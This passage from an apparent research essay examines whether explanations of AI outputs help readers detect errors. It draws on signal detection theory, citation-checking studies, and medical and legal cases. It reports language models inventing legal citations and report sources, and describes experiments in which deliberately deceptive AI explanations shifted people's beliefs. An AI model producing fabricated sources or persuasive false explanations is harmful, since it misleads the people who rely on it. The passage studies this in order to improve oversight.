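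The database also can't show what share of invented citations people catch, because it omits those that nobody looked up. The steep rise probably reflects both more use of AI and more checking, but it does show that the risk of exposure has not stopped people from filing invented cases. The work of checking also falls on others, and Bloomberg Government reported that judges have complained that the problem distracts from the merits of the cases before them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one American state's court rules now require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which makes the person who benefits from the citation responsible for checking it.

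A real case that a lawyer misdescribes is harder to catch than an invented one, because the case exists and someone has to read the decision to find the error. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Markus Brinsa discusses an American lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

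The 50 latest decisions in Charlotin's database as of late January 2026 fit this pattern. In 47 of them, someone had cited at least one invented case. In 17, someone had misrepresented a real source, and all 17 also involved invented cases or quotations. Perhaps a fake case name prompts people to read the other citations closely, and misdescriptions in otherwise clean filings often go unnoticed. But the database concentrates on fake citations, so it may underrepresent cases of misdescription alone.

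Invented references have also turned up in official reports. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the automated system that penalises Australian welfare recipients, under a government contract worth A$440,000. After the employment department published the report, Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment, the Associated Press reported that October. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay part of its fee.

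Rudge could spot the false book with almost no effort because he knew the supposed author's work. The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. If so, the recommendations did not depend on the invented sources, although those sources would have made the report look better researched.

### Citations that nobody opens

Citations can make people trust an answer more even if they don't check them. Ding and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) by showing people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, and less trust when they had checked the citations. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check.

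In experiments, most people don't open linked sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants opened at least one source 22 to 28 per cent of the time in one earlier study, and about 7 per cent of the time in another study with health questions.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 per cent said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24 per cent said they rarely or never did. Only 13 per cent said they always checked. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, such as search results or websites.

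The two sets of figures measure different things. Someone who "sometimes" checks may still ignore most links, and people may also exaggerate how often they check. The reasons people gave fit the cost-benefit account well. Some checked when a mistake would embarrass them at work, and others didn't check when the task was unimportant. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another 11 per cent of those who answered said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would do little to catch a fluently worded mistake on an unfamiliar subject.

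Even if few readers open a citation, a text with many readers may still get checked. Suppose each reader has a 7 per cent chance of opening a source, independently of the others, and anyone who finds a mistake announces it. The chance that at least one of *n* readers opens it is:

1 − 0.93ⁿ

With 50 readers, that comes to about 97 per cent. Denise's letter has one reader, so the chance is 7 per cent. This may partly explain why citations work better in court filings and published reports than in private letters. Opposing lawyers are also paid to check the citations in court filings.

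### Evidence on the same screen

Warren and colleagues made the sources much easier to open. They showed 208 online workers eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its degree of certainty and two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. One group also got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a control group got neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

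| Group | People who opened every document | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Far more people opened the documents than had clicked on links in the earlier studies. People who had written explanations opened fewer documents, so the explanations seem to have partly replaced the evidence. But the explanations did not clearly change how often people used the verdicts, and the differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Participants who trusted the system less relied more on the evidence.

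The experiment supports giving people easy access to evidence, but it can't show how much the evidence improved decisions, because every group had it. The conditions were also favourable, since the researchers told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, and the documents were short enough to read within a five-minute limit. Participants still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

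In an early version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. People tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question. When evidence is that easy to read, the AI's explanation may add little.

Some participants also treated evidence with statistics as more credible, although they did not know its source. A bank could take advantage of this. "Applicants with your profile default 2.4 times as often" sounds more credible than "your profile concerns us", but Denise can't check either claim.

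### When the mistake is something missing

Every check described so far starts from something written on the page. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied what happens when the mistake is a missing step. They took an AI model's step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about everyday scenes, each with a picture, and altered some of them by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 online workers read one explanation and answered whether it contained a factual or logical error.

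| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Average trust in the system, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Some readers reported errors in sound explanations too, so even the 39.4 per cent probably includes people who had not found the missing step. Some who reported nothing may have thought the step too obvious to state and filled it in themselves. Moral judgements also lack the clear answers of a maze, which may make every kind of flaw harder to spot. Still, the reporting rates for missing steps and the other flaws differ widely. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common flaw in undoctored explanations from six AI models, affecting roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the explanations.

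A reader can check for a contradiction by comparing two statements, and for an invented detail by comparing one statement with the picture. With an omission, there is no statement to check. Denise could confirm that every sentence in the bank's letter is true and still learn nothing about what the bank left out. She also can't check everything it might have left out, because the possibilities are endless.

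A reader can notice that an explanation leaves something out only if they know from another source that it should be included, as the State Farm judges knew about airbags. Denise knows that her pay went up six months ago, so she can notice that the letter doesn't mention it. But she doesn't know what other facts the bank buys or infers about its customers, so she would not notice that a reference to her postcode was missing.

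The same problem arises with Fok and Weld's mazes when the question involves a comparison. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI system picks one as the nearest. If it draws only the route to that exit, a person can confirm that the route is open but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the best route to each exit. Whether a refusal is justified may also depend on facts in the applicant's favour, which a letter listing only the facts against her leaves out.

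In court, the opposing side has a strong motive to find the precedent that a brief left out, and research services flag decisions that later courts have overturned. Nobody has the job of making similar checks on the letter a bank sends Denise.

Telling a checker what to look for can help. When Park and colleagues asked AI models to review the damaged explanations with a general instruction, the models caught 31 per cent of the missing steps. When the instructions described the kinds of error to look for, they caught 79 per cent, and false alarms on sound explanations stayed at 20 per cent. With instructions aimed specifically at omissions, they caught 90 per cent but also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

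A bank could make its omissions easier to catch by stating that its list of reasons is complete: "We used these four facts about you and no others." If the model also used the applicant's postcode, an auditor could prove the statement false by changing the postcode and running the model again. American refusal notices have to list only the principal reasons, so a factor missing from the notice may still have played a part.

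## Telling detection apart from persuasion

A reader who can check a reason still has to draw the right conclusion from it. The third step of the argument holds only if readers reject more wrong outputs without an equal increase in the number of right ones they reject. Many studies of AI explanations instead measure whether people trust the system, whether they like the explanation, or how many decisions they get right overall, and an explanation can improve all three without helping anyone catch a mistake.

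### What trust and accuracy leave out

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with an AI system's help and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. The ratings could have risen just as much if the explanations had persuaded people to approve bad loans.

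People's ratings of their own understanding are not much better evidence. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct an AI system's explanations were and tested whether people could predict the system's decisions. With fully correct explanations, 59 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were only 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent still agreed. On average, the ratings correlated with success at prediction at no more than 0.24, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. The literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes a similar result, in which people's impression of how explainable a system was correlated closely with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy.

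Some researchers therefore study what people do. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how often people relied on the AI, and found that counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single figure increased reliance. But measuring how often people follow advice doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading, because someone who catches no mistakes can score higher than someone who catches most of them. Suppose a bank tests two loan officers on 100 AI decisions, 10 of which are wrong. One officer accepts every decision, catching no mistakes, and is right 90 times. The other catches 8 of the 10 mistakes but also rejects 11 of the 90 correct decisions, so is right 87 times.

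### Sensitivity and bias

The careful officer rejects 80 per cent of wrong outputs (the error detection rate) and about 12 per cent of correct ones (the false alarm rate). The officer who accepts everything has a rate of zero on both. Neither rate means much alone, because a reader can detect every error by rejecting every output.

Psychologists combine the two rates with *signal detection theory*, which they also use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. In this theory, every output makes the reader suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs raise more than some wrong ones. The reader rejects an output when their suspicion passes a threshold.

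*Sensitivity* is how far apart right and wrong outputs look to the reader. *Bias* is how ready the reader is to accept an output of either kind, and depends on where the threshold lies:

sensitivity = z(error detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(error detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into 1, 16 per cent into −1 and about 2 per cent into −2. Someone with a sensitivity of zero rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. Bias is positive when someone leans towards accepting outputs and negative when they lean towards rejecting them.

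Suppose a reader rejects 84 per cent of wrong outputs and 16 per cent of correct ones. Her sensitivity is 2 and her bias is 0. When the system adds explanations, she rejects 50 per cent of wrong outputs and 2 per cent of correct ones. Her sensitivity is still 2, but her bias is now 1. The explanations have persuaded her to accept more outputs without making her any better at telling wrong ones from correct ones.

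*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a shift of this kind among 290 people in Britain. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a given theme linked some of them, sometimes with help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed detectably between people who had the AI's help and people who worked alone. But those who saw its recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold fell by 0.19, and by 0.34 if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their threshold. This threshold was for saying that a theme was present, which is not quite the same as accepting the AI's advice, but comparing accuracy alone would have missed the change.

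Explanations can also make reviewers more likely to reject recommendations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had AI models review another model's recommendations. The reviewers caught almost every error with or without a detailed trace, but the most susceptible one rejected 58 per cent of correct recommendations without the trace and 96 per cent with it.

### Eight hard science problems

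*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment from which both measures can be calculated. The participants were high school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight problems from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, along with an AI system's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Most of the problems were too hard for participants to solve, so they could seldom check an answer by working it out. Each wrong judgement cost them 25 cents of their bonus.

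Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an after-the-fact explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity | Bias towards accepting | Explanations rated helpful |
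|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues do not report sensitivity or bias. Those two columns come from putting their acceptance rates into the formulas above.

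They describe traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative", meaning that people accepted more answers, right or wrong. The figures for one-sided explanations partly fit this description. People who read one-sided explanations accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. But the increase was much larger for right answers, so both their sensitivity and their bias went up.

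The description fits traces less well. People who read a trace accepted 75 per cent of right answers, compared with 60 per cent in the group without explanations, but both groups accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers. The traces evidently helped people recognise right answers, but did not help them catch wrong ones because they also became more willing to accept answers in general. If people with traces had kept their sensitivity of 0.57 but had the bias of the group without explanations, they would have rejected about 54 per cent of wrong answers and 32 per cent of right ones, which is almost exactly what people did when they read arguments for and against. On these figures, traces and two-sided explanations were about equally informative, but people who read two-sided explanations were more cautious about accepting answers.

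Overall accuracy would hide this difference, because it is about 60 per cent for both the trace and the two-sided explanation. When half the answers are wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. People's ratings would be misleading, because they most often said that the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, yet they caught the fewest mistakes with it. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly.

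All of these differences are uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the error detection rate is 36 to 56 per cent without an explanation and 43 to 63 per cent with arguments for and against. A trace appears to raise sensitivity by 0.42, but a rough calculation gives an interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, which could widen after accounting for each person making eight judgements. The clearest result on wrong answers is that people were more likely to accept them after reading one-sided arguments than after reading both sides.

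The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues looks more like pure persuasion. Calculated from their figures, sensitivity was 0.98 with or without a written explanation of the AI's verdict, while the bias towards accepting rose from 0.12 to 0.22 with the explanation. That rise could also be due to chance. The results of the two experiments could differ because participants in the fact-checking experiment had the evidence on the same screen, so the explanation had little to add. The science students had almost nothing else to go on, and even an unreliable explanation may have contained some clues.

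### Empty reasons at the photocopier

The best-known evidence that people respond to the mere presence of a reason comes from an experiment in a New York university library. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) describe how an experimenter approached 120 people about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a reason, either "because I'm in a rush" or the empty "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

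| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Big favour | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

Ellen Langer and her colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script when little is at stake, agreeing to a request if it comes with something that sounds like a reason. When the request takes more effort to fulfil, they pay attention to what the reason is.

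Later writers often left out the bottom row and described the experiment as proof that any reason will do. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), traces this version through a business book and a paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Gelman also shows that the data are weak, with only 15 or 16 people in each small-favour group. With small and big favours combined, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

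A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that people listened to the reason they were given. They agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel sick. Two of its studies failed to reproduce the original result. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

Even taken at face value, the experiment suggests that an empty reason would not persuade Denise, because a refused loan matters a great deal to her. The loan officer is more like someone granting a small favour, because Denise's file is one of hundreds.

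Researchers have tested AI systems with *placebo explanations*, which look like explanations but give no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019) tested them in an app that recommended food. Thirty people saw either no explanations, placebo explanations or real ones, and the placebos led to about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. It also measured trust, so it can't show whether the placebos led anyone to accept a bad recommendation. It is mostly useful as a warning about ratings. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), whose placebos restated what people had already been told, concludes that researchers should not rely on users' ratings unless they also have an objective measure.

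### Length, style and false explanations

Language models rarely give reasons as empty as the one at the photocopier. Their explanations are usually long, fluent and relevant, and a reader could reasonably treat those qualities as signs that an answer is right. But they are unreliable signs when a model's explanations for wrong answers have them to the same degree.

In the experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' explanations of answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of the experiments varied the length of the explanations, and longer ones made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

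Steyvers and colleagues also compared people's estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. The model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did. The explanations therefore left out useful information about the model's reliability. When the researchers changed the wording to match the probabilities, so that an uncertain answer began with an expression of doubt, people became less overconfident and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

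Persuasive style had less effect than might be expected. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style and shown word by word, as in a chatbot.

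The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy, but people who read neutral ones followed the AI more often than people who saw only its predictions. Persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and their effect was less certain. Reliance tapered off when the style became extreme, perhaps because readers found the exaggeration off-putting.

Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People in every group relied more on right predictions than on wrong ones, but much of the extra reliance that came with explanations was on wrong ones. This explains how reliance could rise without any gain in accuracy. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it supports a hypothesis better than a firm conclusion.

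In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's verdict. They asked 589 people to rate how true various statements were, from 1 to 5. An AI system then called each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and people could revise their ratings. Half the groups also saw an explanation that GPT-3, an early language model, had written to support the verdict.

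When the system wrongly called a false news headline true, the verdict alone raised belief in the headline by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. When the system wrongly called a true headline false, the verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

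Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the verdict would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. For false headlines, these explanations raised belief by 0.35 points less than valid ones did. For true headlines, the difference was too uncertain to show that invalid logic mattered. Readers without other sources had a better chance of noticing a gap in the logic than a false premise, because the gap is visible in the explanation itself and a false premise usually isn't.

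Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. Lies may not be more convincing, though, because people who already have roughly the right belief have little reason to change it after an honest explanation, while a deceptive one can change it a lot. The researchers had also selected the explanations for quality, so the experiment shows that well-chosen false explanations can mislead people, but not how often ordinary ones do.

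### Accepting a decision and accepting a procedure

"Acceptance" can also refer to whether someone thinks the bank treated them fairly. Denise might think the bank handled her application fairly because it asked for relevant facts and applied the same rule to everyone. She could still believe it got her income wrong. She might also resent an unexplained refusal even if she knew she couldn't afford the loan. Lord Mustill's argument in Doody rested partly on this kind of fairness, which gives people a claim to reasons even if those reasons expose no mistake.

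The experiments by Palod, Marusich, Danry and their colleagues tested what people thought of outputs. Nobody in them had lost a loan or a benefit, and a physics problem involves no procedure that could treat someone unfairly. The results therefore don't show whether explanations make people feel fairly treated. A study of that question would have to include some wrong decisions and ask people separately whether the procedure was fair and whether the decision was right.

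If explanations do make a procedure seem fairer, people could become either more or less likely to catch mistakes. Someone who feels the bank has dealt with her honestly may see no reason to look for an error, or she may trust its complaints process enough to use it. Improving a procedure also does not guarantee better outputs. For example, EDPS (2025), the body that supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself lead to better outcomes. A high fairness rating is therefore no better evidence that people are catching mistakes than a high trust rating.

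### When more acceptance is a gain

One defence of persuasive explanations is that most AI outputs may be right. If people reject too many correct outputs, an explanation that makes them more willing to accept them will improve their decisions, even if they get no better at spotting mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies this idea by proposing that systems show supporting explanations when a user's trust is low. Its researchers expected this to reduce wrongful rejections without an equal rise in over-reliance.

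Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong because people who trust a nearly perfect system are rarely mistaken. The table shows what would happen at other error rates if people accepted and rejected answers as they did in that experiment.

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | No explanation | Arguments for the output | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 271 wrong accepted, 198 right rejected | 290 wrong accepted, 130 right rejected | 234 wrong accepted, 161 right rejected |
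| 100 | 54 wrong accepted, 356 right rejected | 58 wrong accepted, 234 right rejected | 47 wrong accepted, 291 right rejected |
| 10 | 5 wrong accepted, 392 right rejected | 6 wrong accepted, 257 right rejected | 5 wrong accepted, 320 right rejected |

With 500 wrong outputs, readers make the fewest mistakes overall when they see both sides, but with 100 or 10, they make the fewest when they see only the arguments in favour. Both approaches lead to the same number of mistakes when about 36 per cent of outputs are wrong. In practice, people would probably reject fewer outputs once they noticed that a system was usually right. They might also be better judges of an easier task. With 100 wrong outputs, someone who accepted everything would make 100 mistakes, far fewer than any of these readers.

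These totals count the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the two explanations do equal harm when only about 5 per cent of outputs are wrong. Above that rate, showing readers both sides does less harm.

Signal detection theory gives a general rule for how suspicious a reader should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets it out for people who check AI-assisted work. Leaving aside any reward for correct judgements, it comes to:

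threshold = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right output ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

The reader should reject an output if the ratio between the evidence's likelihood in a wrong output and its likelihood in a right one is at least the threshold. With a threshold of 9, for example, the evidence would have to be at least nine times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones.

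Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that 5 per cent of the bank's refusals are wrong, so the first ratio is 95 ÷ 5, or 19. A fruitless complaint would cost Denise £10 of her time, and accepting a wrong refusal would cost her the loan's £600 value to her. Her threshold is 19 × 10 ÷ 600, or about 0.3, so she should complain even if the letter seems three times as likely to come from a correct refusal as from a wrong one. For the bank, reopening a correct refusal might cost £30 in staff time, and letting a wrong one stand might lose £60 in profit. The officer's threshold would be 19 × 30 ÷ 60, or 9.5. A persuasive explanation could therefore move the officer closer to the right threshold for the bank while moving Denise further from the right one for her.

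Anyone making this defence also has to say why explanations are a good way to increase acceptance. If people reject too many correct outputs, the bank could tell them how often the system is right. They would then have a reason to accept more, and could adjust as the error rate changed. A fluent explanation of each output pushes them to accept more without telling them how much more.

A single error rate can also hide large differences between groups. The bank's averaging rule makes few mistakes about people with steady pay but many about people whose pay has recently risen. Suppose 5 per cent of all refusals are wrong, but 40 per cent are wrong among people with a recent pay rise. An officer who trusts every refusal as much as the 5 per cent figure warrants will accept far too many refusals in Denise's group. To correct this, the officer needs to know that her pay has recently risen, so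 an explanation that showed her current pay beside the twelve-month average would help more than one that gave reasons for the refusal.

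## What happens when people read explanations of wrong answers

Before 2020, most experiments seemed to show that AI explanations helped people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI systems in those experiments were better at the task than the people they advised, so anything that made people follow the advice more often would have raised their scores. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI system's help. The system alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so people would have done better to accept every answer without reading the explanations.

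Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people, who either judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. People with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

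*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) describes a study in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, and half of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a normal model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not make up for the loss.

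The biased model's explanations showed what was wrong with it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features of the images, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a highlighted patch shows only which part of an image influenced the model, so the clinician still has to work out what the model found there and why it is a bad reason for the diagnosis.

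Later experiments differ in how much harm they found from explanations of wrong answers. The harm seems to depend on the reader's expertise and attention, the kind of task, and the form of the explanation, although few experiments separate these factors cleanly.

### Lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared lay people with doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. They asked 623 lay people to judge from photographs whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI system, which got 10 right and 2 wrong. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by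 a language model.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation formats that helped people most when the AI was right also hurt them most when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people more willing to accept any diagnosis. After statistical adjustment, a wrong diagnosis lowered people's performance by 4.8 points more with a written explanation than without one. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 9.3 points, so the extra harm could be small.

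The written explanations rarely described features that were not there, and more often treated an ambiguous feature as a clear sign of disease. For one harmless mole that the AI had called a melanoma, the explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can see in the photograph that the mole is a bit lopsided, which seems to confirm the diagnosis, but can't check whether that much lopsidedness points to cancer. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

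Written explanations still produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis alone, because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, explanations and the diagnosis alone would do equally well when the AI was right about 58 per cent of the time. That calculation counts all mistakes equally, but a person who wrongly accepts that a melanoma is harmless may die of it.

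Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name up to three possible diseases from a photograph. Their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever kind of explanation they saw. This isn't strong evidence that expertise protects people, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first choice was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases, and a physician who would have got a case wrong anyway can't do worse by following bad advice. The lay people chose between two answers and were right about 70 per cent of the time, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more.

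A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, is fairer. More of the students were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as answering correctly only when the AI was right. But that definition also covers someone who ignored the AI and lacked the skill to diagnose the other cases. The result fits the idea that expertise helps people resist bad advice, but doesn't prove it.

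Lead author Orson Xu gives a plausible reason why expertise would matter. Experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, but for someone with less experience, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them," Xu told Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians' advantage also seemed to depend on making their own diagnosis first. When they saw the AI's diagnosis and written explanation before doing so, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher. Denise's loan officer is in the same position if each file opens with the system's refusal and the reasons for it.

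Explanations may also do little for experts when the AI is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI system's predictions. It rose to 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the predictions, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

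### A trial in which explanations seemed to work

A trial with American radiologists had more hopeful results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

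Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that reading the reasoning had helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model offer little support for this.

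| What radiologists saw | Model's accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

There are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases where the accompanying text was correct from cases where it contained errors. Radiologists followed about 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses when they had a step-by-step explanation, no better than when they had almost no explanation. They followed more of the right diagnoses with the step-by-step explanation, but they also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it did not.

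Spitzer and colleagues checked whether the better advice accounted for the result. They kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three forms or wrong in all three. Accuracy was then 94.0 per cent with step-by-step explanations, 95.8 per cent with the list of five and 89.6 per cent with the diagnosis alone, and step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. They note that this check discards the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also leaves little data, since the percentages are consistent with keeping as few as eight of the 20 cases. In another check, they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, and accuracy was still highest with step-by-step explanations.

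The trial therefore leaves open whether step-by-step explanations improve radiologists' accuracy when the quality of the advice stays the same. It gives little reason to think they help radiologists catch wrong diagnoses. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so radiologists could have raised their scores just by following the model more often, which is the same problem Bansal and colleagues found in the early experiments.

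The result for the list of five is surprising, because a list of alternatives should remind a doctor that the first suggestion may be wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth diagnosis. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format. Radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes without it, but the trial counted any match with the model's diagnosis as following it.

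### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

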